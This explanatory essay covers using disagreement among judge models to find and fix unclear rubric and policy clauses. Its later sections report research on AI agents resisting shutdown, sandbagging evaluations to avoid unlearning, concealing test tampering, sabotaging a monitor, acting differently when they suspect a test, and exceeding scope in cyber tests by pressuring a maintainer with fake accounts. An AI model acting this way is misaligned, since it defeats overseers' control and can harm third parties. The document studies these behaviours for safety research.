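| Revised using the experts' answers | 55.2–60.5% |
| Revised using the experts' own labels and reasons for 120 disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |

Having the model revise the codebook without the experts' answers didn't help, because the disagreements and rationales it was given could show that a rule was unclear but not what the experts meant by it. With the experts' answers, the best revision raised F1 from 0.30 to 0.53 on the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement, but only from 0.66 to 0.67 on the ten that had caused the least. If longer instructions were simply better, the two groups would probably have improved more evenly, so this is fairly good evidence that the answers resolved real ambiguities.

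The result is weaker evidence for using the models' rationales, because the researchers did not try writing the questions without them. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the disputed remarks and rationales alongside the experts' answers, accuracy was 55.2%, slightly below the 56.2% from the answers alone. Adding the summary of recurring ambiguities instead gave 58.0%, and letting the model also revise other labels that the answers mentioned gave 60.5%. The researchers used the models' disagreement to choose the remarks for the most accurate codebook, but the reasons in it came from the experts.

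The study also lacked a placebo and covered a single project. The experts who answered the questions had also labelled the test remarks, so their answers may have reflected decisions they remembered. Each of the six models labelled a remark only once, so the disagreement was between models rather than between runs of the same model.

We could test the loop directly by adding one more version of each of the 200 hospital complaints. In one version, we would choose the missing fact by comparing rationales, and in the other, by taking the first unanswered question from the hospital's checklist. If both versions led to the same accuracy, the rationales would not be worth the extra runs.

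## Clarifying rules and rubrics

Suppose everyone agrees that the patient in the nurse's case said aloud that her sister could see the record. The hospital's policy allows staff to show records to relatives "with the patient's consent". The model's verdicts still differ because it accepts spoken consent in some runs and expects a signed form in others. Phoning the ward would not help, since the ambiguity is now in the policy.

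If 40 complaints a year involve spoken consent, one sentence added to the policy can settle all of them, but a mistake in that sentence can make all 40 verdicts wrong. The policy's author has to decide whether spoken consent counts, even if they never considered it before, because they have the authority to say what the policy means.

He et al., who described the elevator robot, point out that courts can consult records of legislative debates when a law is unclear. The principles that companies write for training AI models come without a comparable record, so judge models have less help interpreting them. A short note on the purpose of each clause would help whoever has to interpret it later.

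### What opposing rationales show about a rule

When judge models disagree about a rule, their rationales can show what kind of edit the rule needs. Zhang and colleagues used three models to check responses against OpenAI's specification. Pairs of these models agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three models was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

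In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loans, and the response gave a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the response compliant because the example was educational and revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI's o3 judged it non-compliant because the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. A sentence in the rules saying whether educational examples need a disclaimer would settle the disagreement.

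In another case, a user wanted to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing a principle that lets the assistant push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected, citing an exception for transforming material that users provide. Because the judges relied on different clauses, the specification would need a rule for which clause takes priority, rather than a definition of a term.

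Judges can also agree on a verdict when the specification has a gap. When a user asked for instructions for building self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Every response passed the compliance check because the specification does not distinguish a helpful refusal from a bare one. The differences between the models' responses were the sign of a gap. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Comparing how models act on a rule is therefore another way to find clauses that need work.

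### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

He et al. tested whether editing a rule can get models to interpret it the same way. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges gave a yes or no and a confidence score but no reasons, so the study tests whether disagreement can guide editing, but not whether rationales can.

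To represent different reasonable readings, the researchers adapted 12 interpretive strategies from a handbook on legal interpretation by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner.

| Strategy | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the words as written, without guessing at their purpose |
| Broad | Apply the rule in the way that best serves its purpose |
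| Ordinary meaning | Give words their everyday sense unless the context is technical |
| Omitted case | Leave out anything the rule neither mentions nor implies |
| General terms | Apply general words to everything they cover |
| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete |
| Grammar | Follow the structure of the sentence |
| Whole principle | Read the rule as a whole |
| Consistent usage | Give a repeated word the same meaning each time |
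| Surplus meaning | Assume that every word adds something |
| Harmonisation | Read the parts so that they do not conflict |
| Specific over general | Let a specific instruction override a general one |

Suppose the hospital's policy lets nurses tell relatives about "diagnosis and medication". A judge using negative implication would treat this list as complete and object if a nurse shared a test result. A judge using the broad strategy might accept the disclosure because the relative needs the result to look after the patient.

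One way to use the strategies is to leave the rule unchanged and tell every judge to follow the same strategy. When the researchers tried this on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had divided the judges most, it usually lowered the entropy, but the best strategy varied. For a rule about flexibility and human control, negative implication lowered the entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, while the omitted-case strategy left it at about the same level, 0.67. This approach suits those who have to apply a rule they can't edit, such as a hospital applying a national law. Choosing a strategy still means choosing between meanings, but giving no strategy isn't neutral either, since all five judges then leaned towards broad readings on average.

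The other use is to rewrite the rule until all 12 strategies give the same verdict. If D(c, s) is the entropy of the 12 verdicts on conversation s under rule c, the aim is to find the rule that minimises

max over s of D(c, s) + λ Ω(c)

The first term is the disagreement on the most divisive conversation. Ω(c) penalises undesirable rules, such as very long ones or ones far from the original, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In practice, the researchers minimised the average disagreement over a set of difficult conversations, on which the strategies had split at least 4 to 8. A single model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave all 12 verdicts.

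They tried two methods with a smaller model as the editor:

- **Prompting.** The editor saw the rule and three difficult conversations, and wrote ten revisions. The researchers kept the revision with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Agreement between the strategies made up 80% of the editor's reward, and closeness to the original wording made up 20%.

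The best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement on 5,000 new conversations. For Rule 42, on threats to humanity, the average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The first figure is about what we would get if one strategy in 12 gave a different verdict in every conversation, and the second if that happened in roughly one conversation in 12. Under the new version, the model is to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Because one model supplied all the verdicts, the result doesn't show that different models would agree when applying the new wording.

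The entropy also can't show whether the revised rule still means the same thing, since a rule that no response could break would have an entropy of zero. The original Rule 2 required each response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised version only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. The entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule on a strict reading, but it satisfies the revised rule on any reading. However, the revision also removes the duty to oppose torture, so a response that described torture without criticising it would break the original rule but could satisfy the new one.

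To check for such changes, the researchers asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. Each person gave a score of 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The revised Rule 2 averaged 0.43. A majority accepted it and each of the other four revisions by the same editor, which had trained on all five rules together, but a majority accepted only one of the five revisions from prompting. One of the rejected revisions turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". The check was useful, but it only compared two texts, and a revision can stay close to the original without matching what its author intended.

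### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure much closer to the loop, because their editor saw the judges' rationales. They used human labels, meaning scores or verdicts from people, only to evaluate the result. The procedure works as follows:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judge models apply each clause to some sample texts. They answer pass, fail or not applicable, and give a rationale of one or two sentences.
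3. For each clause, the procedure calculates how often two judges disagree, using all 10 possible pairs. It selects the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of those in a rubric.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after reading the texts that divided the judges and the judges' rationales. If there are texts that all five judges passed and others that all five failed, the new clause includes some as examples.
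5. The judges score new texts using the edited rubric.

An extra stage was meant to have ordinary code handle simple clauses, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored news summaries from SummEval, chatbot replies to medical questions from HealthBench, and conversational replies from USR Topical-Chat. Scoring these with six versions of the rubrics took 129,770 requests.

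The most important comparison was with a random-clause control, in which the editor rewrote an equal number of clauses that the procedure had not selected, using the same prompt and the same rule for examples. This is similar to a placebo clarification, except that the control edits might help. The comparison shows whether it matters which clauses the editor rewrites.

Han and Kim measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their measure of agreement with people differed between datasets, so the figures in the last column are not comparable with each other.

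| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with the random-clause control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, agreement among judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.092 for the increase. Editing random clauses had little effect, so the judges' disagreement identified clauses that they read differently. But the judges came no closer to the experts on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The confidence interval for the change was −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

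Before the experiment, Han and Kim decided to count a change in agreement among judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The changes on the other two datasets did not meet this standard. On HealthBench, the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the test items, and none of them had suitable examples, so a null result there is weak evidence. The 0.023 decline in agreement with physicians was also not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

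The random-clause control matched people better than the full procedure did on all three datasets. The differences were small, from 0.007 to 0.022, and every interval included zero. These results make it harder to argue that a real benefit went undetected, but they don't show that editing disputed clauses does harm.

The edited rubric did not make every judge more consistent either. On SummEval, it reduced how often Gemini's scores differed between repeated runs from 10% to 5%, but raised the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 9% to 11%. The judges may also have agreed more because the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may interpret wording similarly.

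The rationales were still useful for finding faults. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of questions failed this criterion, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake but returned only a score, so there was no way to tell why. From Haiku's explanation, the rubric's author could see that Haiku had understood the response and that the criterion's negative wording had probably led it to the wrong answer.

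### How judges agree on the wrong reading

Suppose three of five judges read a hospital's consent clause as allowing spoken consent, and two read it as requiring a signed form. Six of the 10 pairs of judges disagree, so the clause goes to an editor, who reads the rationales and adds "Consent may be spoken or written." All five judges now accept spoken consent, and the rate of disagreement falls from 60% to zero. But if the hospital meant to require signed consent, all five are now wrong, including the two who were right before the edit.

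As in the study of tutors' remarks, the rationales show two readings but not which one the hospital intended. The editor will probably choose the reading that most judges share or that sounds more natural to it, and Han and Kim suggest that something like this happened on SummEval. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to resolve them.

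Judges often make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for choosing the majority reading. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
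|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The gap between models and people was much smaller for task quality, which evaluators could check against the task's requirements. Averaging more judges did not close the gap, because the average moved towards the models' shared view. So a clause with checkable requirements is safer to clarify automatically than one about whether a reply sounds natural.

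*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern on seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales. It compared language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On all seven sets, the automated judges agreed more with each other than with people. On the 84 ratings where a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Adding another kind of judge may therefore do little to protect against a shared misreading.

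Part of the reason may be that human raters follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. On a set of learners' essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models never put more than about 4% there. The rubric's top level required grammar like a native speaker's, and the raters may have been more generous than that wording suggests. This explanation is uncertain because another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, read the same text and agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing the explanation by adding sample essays for each level, which could show judges a convention that the rubric's author follows but didn't write down.

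Shared mistakes also affect how judges grade other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The paper recommends measuring this error for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers. For the hospital, this means checking a judge against real decisions on complaints before relying on it, even if several other judges agree.

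### Inferring how human raters reasoned

Many organisations have past decisions but no record of the reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct those reasons and use them to write clearer guidelines. They gave a reasoning model each text and the original guidelines, and had it rate the text 16 times. They kept the first reasoning trace that reached the same rating as the human raters. For example, if people had given a story 2 out of 5 for complexity, the researchers kept the first trace that ended in a 2.

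They then used these traces to rewrite the guidelines in two stages. A model first summarised ten traces for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It then extracted short criticisms from 50 traces per level, such as that the plot was incoherent. The researchers grouped similar criticisms and had the model write a fuller description of each level from the most typical ones. The original guidelines had described a story of middling complexity as one that "lacks depth in certain areas". Under the new ones, raters had to look for characters, events and themes, and consider how well the story developed and connected them.

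Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, then rated new texts with both versions. The table gives results for guidelines based on traces from DeepSeek R1. It reports agreement with people as Kendall's tau and agreement among models as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | With people, original | With people, refined | Among models, original | Among models, refined |
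|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.580 | 0.621 |
| How engaging a story is | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.883 | 0.810 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.405 | 0.501 |
| Fluency of news summaries | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.352 | 0.395 |

On average, the models' ratings moved closer to people's ratings and to each other's. For one story that people had rated 2 for complexity, Claude gave 1 and DeepSeek gave 3 under the old guidelines, and both gave 2 under the new ones. For engaging stories, however, the models agreed less with each other but more with people. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the original guidelines had encouraged a bias that the models shared. A procedure that rewarded only agreement among models would have rejected this revision.

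Traces from another model, gpt-oss-120b, led to smaller average gains, raising agreement with people to 0.341. The researchers also showed the model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone might reach it. Guidelines based on these after-the-fact explanations improved agreement with people on all three tasks tested, though only to 0.330 on the engaging stories. Such explanations can therefore be useful when a company does not provide full reasoning traces.

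A matching rating doesn't prove that the model reasoned as the person did. A model could rate a story 2 because of its ending, while the human raters gave it a 2 because of its grammar. The method also has to skip any text for which none of the 16 ratings matches, and these may be the cases in which people followed a convention the model hasn't learned. Where several people had rated each text, the researchers excluded texts with widely differing ratings, so the results provide little evidence about cases on which people disagree.

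Human labels may explain why this method improved agreement with people when Han and Kim's did not. With labels, the reconstructed reasoning at least has to lead to the verdict that people gave, while an editor without labels can choose any reading that makes the judges agree. But the studies also differ in their models, measures and edits. On SummEval, the one dataset they share and the source of the news summaries in the table, even the guidelines based on human labels brought no statistically significant gain in agreement with people, although agreement among models on factual consistency rose significantly. The study mainly compared these guidelines with the original ones, not with equally detailed ones written without labels, so some of the gains elsewhere may have come from the added detail.

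### A procedure for clarifying a rule

Together, the studies support having models find unclear clauses and people decide what those clauses mean. For the hospital's policy, this could work as follows.

1. **Find the contested clauses.** Have several judge models apply each clause to past complaints and give short rationales. Rank the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagree, and read the rationales on both sides. Set aside disagreements that come from missing facts or misread instructions, since a new definition would not fix them. It is also worth drawing a random sample of complaints on which all the judges agree, because they may share a misreading.

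2. **Ask the policy's author.** Describe a real complaint and ask for a verdict and a reason, such as "The patient said yes but signed nothing. Did she consent under this policy?" Don't mention which reading most of the models chose, as this could influence the answer. Include the sample of unanimous complaints as well. If the author is unavailable, the original instructions and past decisions are the next best source. In that case, a model can suggest reasons for past decisions, and someone who took part in them can pick the ones that fit. Where the author wants to keep a term open, the policy should say who decides individual cases.

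3. **Make a small edit.** If the answer is that consent must be in writing, add that sentence and, if possible, one example that meets the requirement and one that doesn't. Then ask the author to think of a case that would get different verdicts under the old and new wording. For Rule 2, this question would have brought up a response that describes torture without criticising it. Any such difference should be one that the author wants. Record the reason for the edit next to the clause, so that the next person to revise the policy doesn't have to reconstruct it.

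4. **Check the edit against human labels.** Have people who know the policy judge new complaints without seeing the models' verdicts. Run the judges on these complaints with the old wording, the new wording and a control edit, and report their agreement with each other separately from their agreement with people. If only their agreement with each other improves, go back to the author with the complaints that the judges still get wrong. If their agreement with people falls, restore the old wording until someone has found out why. The labelled complaints are worth keeping, because the hospital will need to repeat the check after the next edit or model update.

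## Telling confusion from bad motives in tests of AI agents

The loop can also help explain why an AI agent did something alarming in a test. The agent's action takes the place of the verdict, and its reasoning trace usually supplies the rationale. If the trace suggests the agent misread its instructions, researchers clarify them and run the test again.

*Why did my model do that?* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The agent may have wanted to escape monitoring, or it may have made a mistake or misunderstood the job. The company can deal with a misunderstanding by rewriting the instructions, but if the agent wants to escape monitoring, rewriting them wouldn't make it safe to use.

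### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of mathematics problems. A drive to survive could explain this, but so could conflicting instructions. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to find out which explanation was right by running their own version of the test, mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

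The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it also received a message that its next request would shut it down. If it made that request, it could never submit the answers the user wanted. The researchers ran five versions of the test 1,000 times each.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
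| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a threat to wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate without a warning makes Gemini's behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. In those runs, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or find out what the shutdown would do. With the warning, Gemini failed to comply in 16% of runs, where its behaviour ranged from looking through files to interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

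Rajamanoharan and Nanda then read the traces from the runs with the warning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least to keep its progress. They took this to mean that it was unclear to Gemini which instruction took priority, so they added a statement specifying this. The new instructions also told the model to comply by requesting the next problem, because in some runs it had tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

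The last two versions test whether the model was trying to survive. If it was, it should have shown some resistance again when threatened with deletion, and also after finishing the problems, but it didn't resist in either case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work in other tests. They also accept that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, which this test is too noisy to measure. The clarification changed both the priority and the explanation of how to comply, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A model also had no reason to react to the threat of deletion if it didn't believe it.

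### Why Palisade still found resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's follow-up, which covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instructions affected how often the models resisted shutdown, but some models interfered with it in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user's message.

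*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives more detail about the three most capable models. With no instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. When they told it that this instruction took priority over all others, resistance fell to 2%.

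Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown as resistance, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda also counted saving work or a brief look at the files. Palisade's definition is narrower, so it can't explain why Palisade found more resistance.

The wording of the prompts explains more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test and found them less effective than their own. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, put prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's into Palisade's test and used Palisade's definition of resistance. With Palisade's original prompts, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own, larger sample. With the new prompts, it never resisted in 100 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 3%, but the result supports the view that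 the prompts made the difference.

The results also depend on which models are tested. Google DeepMind's experiments did not include Grok 4, the model that clearer instructions helped least. Grok 4's 2% under the strongest instruction therefore doesn't contradict the perfect compliance of Gemini, o3 and o4-mini in those experiments.

Thorstad warns against concluding much about catastrophic risks from these results, partly because they come from one task in which the models could do no serious harm, and partly because Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that persisted. The point about Grok 4 applies only to the versions that instructed the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models usually resisted. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything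 except interrupt it.

### Did the clarification remove a confusion?

A nurse who continues her ward round after a fire alarm may not know that the alarm takes priority, or she may know this and care more about finishing. A notice that says "Leave at once, whatever you are doing" would probably get her out of the building either way, so her leaving wouldn't show which explanation was right. Similarly, the sentence about shutdown may have cleared up the model's confusion, or it may have added a command that outweighs a tendency the model still has.

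One commenter on the Google DeepMind post on LessWrong, an online forum, argued for the second reading. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The commenter thought the models had followed this reasoning but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can stop each bad behaviour by naming it in the prompt, but they can't think of every one in advance. The sentence about shutdown, for example, would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

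A reply argued that the results can be explained by the agents' tendency to follow instructions, combined with avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt their current task. If so, the experiments are not evidence that the agents seek to avoid shutdown in general, although they don't rule it out.

The first commenter answered that the distinction makes little difference to the danger. A model could conclude in every conversation that shutdown would interfere with its current goal, and so resist almost everywhere without any lasting drive to survive. The other side considered this much less dangerous, because people could then set the model's goals and limits in plain language, including a rule that shutdown always comes first.

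Neither side thinks that the experiments demonstrate a survival drive, and Schlatter and colleagues also describe the models as resisting to complete their task. The two sides disagree about whether the models understood that they should allow the shutdown. Some of Palisade's prompts left little room for confusion. In the BlueDot replication, o4-mini still resisted in about one run in seven under the original prompt, which included an instruction to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Grok 4 resisted in most runs under a similar instruction. If the models had only been unsure whether to stop before finishing, these instructions should have settled the question.

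Another commenter made the same point by saying that if someone gives you a maths quiz and tells you to let go of your pen if anybody tries to take it, you wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the test was more like an escape room. If you find the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, you may well assume that this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's traces often contained this sort of reasoning. On this account, the model was still confused, but about what kind of situation it was in.

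### Tests that could separate the two readings

More runs of the same experiment would not settle the dispute, because both readings predict that the models will comply with the clarified instructions. The following tests should give different results depending on which reading is correct.

| Test | If the model was confused | If a tendency remains |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model the original instructions in a separate conversation and ask which comes first | It is wrong or unsure | It answers that shutdown comes first, but resists during the task |
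| State the priority plainly in one version and emphatically in another | Both work equally well | The emphatic version works better |
| Keep the priority clear but make the task far more important | It still complies | Some resistance returns |
| Give a general rule that requests to stop come before any task, then interrupt the model in some other way | It follows the rule | It complies mainly with requests that the instructions name |

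The first test is easy to run, but a model can give the right answer when asked even if it didn't consider that answer while working. Similarly, models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. A correct answer would therefore be evidence against simple confusion, but it wouldn't prove a bad motive.

Grok 4's results look like the pattern in the second row, which is expected if a tendency remains, since only the strongest instruction brought its resistance close to zero. But Palisade's instructions differed in content as well as emphasis, and a proper test would vary only the emphasis.

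The third test fills a gap in the Google DeepMind experiments, which made shutdown worse for the model but did not raise the value of the task. If the models were protecting the task, its value is the more important thing to vary. The BlueDot replication also proposes raising the pressure to finish the task and changing the shutdown mechanism, to see whether resistance returns when there is no obvious ambiguity.

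The fourth test comes from the exchange on LessWrong. The first commenter predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance. The other side agreed, but on the grounds that the model can't tell what the user intends in such a strange situation. The general rule therefore has to mention requests to stop, because otherwise its failure would fit both explanations.

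A participant in the discussion also suggested replacing the maths task with a goal that the model acquires in training. One of the researchers expected this to produce stronger resistance. The new test would show whether the model still follows a clear instruction when the competing goal comes from training rather than the prompt.

### Deliberately low scores

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), a companion to *Why did my model do that?*, uses clarification to diagnose sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The researchers told a model that they were evaluating it for deployment and gave it an arithmetic test. During the test, the model read in a file that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning (further training to remove abilities).

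DeepSeek R1 can answer nearly all such questions, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's traces often quoted a sentence from the prompt about wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed, then combined it with the rule in the file to conclude that the user wanted a low score. Without the traces, the low scores look like an attempt to avoid unlearning.

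The researchers wrote two clearer versions of the test. In both, they removed the sentence about deployment and made the file longer. In one version, they added a comment marking the section on consequences as for developers only. In the other, they moved the section to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to its rate when it had an incentive to do well, and o3's fell to zero.

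Neither version ordered the model to score well, so this is better evidence of confusion than the shutdown experiments. However, the longer file and the new labels may also have distracted the model from the threat. If the model mentioned the consequences less often in its traces after the change, it may have had less reason to protect itself.

A more obvious clarification worked less well. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum mathematical abilities, R1 still scored low in about 35% of 143 runs. In many traces it acknowledged the new sentence but gave the file more weight. Someone who had tried only this sentence might have concluded that R1 was protecting itself. It is therefore worth checking the traces to see whether the model interpreted a failed clarification as intended before treating the failure as evidence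 of a bad motive.

A test can also suggest the bad behaviour to the model. In another of the researchers' tests, a model had to report on every file in a directory, and one file was a note from an earlier copy of the model. The note advised leaving certain files out of the report to avoid retraining. A model that left them out may have been protecting itself or simply following the note's suggestion. Clarifying the user's instructions would not show which explanation was right while the note was still there.

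If a model misbehaves under clear instructions, changing one detail at a time can still reveal the reason. In *Why did my model do that?*, R1 took a maths evaluation and found a note admitting that somebody had secretly made the test too easy in order to hide what models could do. When the researchers later asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs if the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in 7.4% if it came from an employee. Changing the note's author affected other models much less. In its traces, R1 expressed doubt about the two notes at similar rates, 12.2% for its own and 16.6% for the employee's, which suggests that the difference wasn't due to greater trust in its own note. The researchers tentatively concluded that R1 was trying to stay consistent with its earlier self. Its behaviour was deceptive, but neither confusion nor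 self-preservation explains it well.

### When the model suspects a test

Gemini often wrote that the shutdown might be a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had a judge model classify what Gemini wrote just after the shutdown message, and checked a sample of the results by hand. Gemini's text raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of those with one.

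The second group was much smaller, so these percentages correspond to about 310 and 140 runs out of 1,000. The warning more than halved the number of runs in which Gemini both suspected a puzzle and failed to comply, but Gemini still suspected one in most of the runs where it resisted. To know whether the suspicion caused the resistance, we would also need to know how often Gemini suspected a puzzle when it complied.

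A clarification can itself make a model think it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment from November in which one added line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. In a test designed to tempt models into cheating, this line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The line gave no new rule about what was allowed, so Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it knew that someone was measuring its behaviour.

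An emphatic sentence about shutdown could have the same effect, since few ordinary tasks include one. A placebo would help here too, such as an equally emphatic instruction about answer format. So would a separate test with a neutral line saying that the task is a test. If either reduced resistance as much as the real clarification did, the model was probably not responding to the information about priority.

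Noticing a test does not always change what a model does. In *Why did my model do that?*, the researchers gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a fundraising email to improve, along with documents showing that the company's technology was used to monitor an ethnic minority. The model sometimes disclosed this to the investors, about equally often whether or not its trace mentioned a possible test. The researchers distinguish between noticing that a situation is artificial and working out what the test measures and adjusting to it, and the latter is the bigger problem for a diagnosis.

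Newer models may adjust their behaviour more often when they notice a test. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its automated audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A conversation counted only if the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

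Even when a model suspects that it is in a simulation, it matters whether it has good reason to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet. A model that believed its targets were simulated was therefore relying on misleading instructions.

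An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

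In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The researchers also asked it directly about the situation, much like the first test in the table above. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

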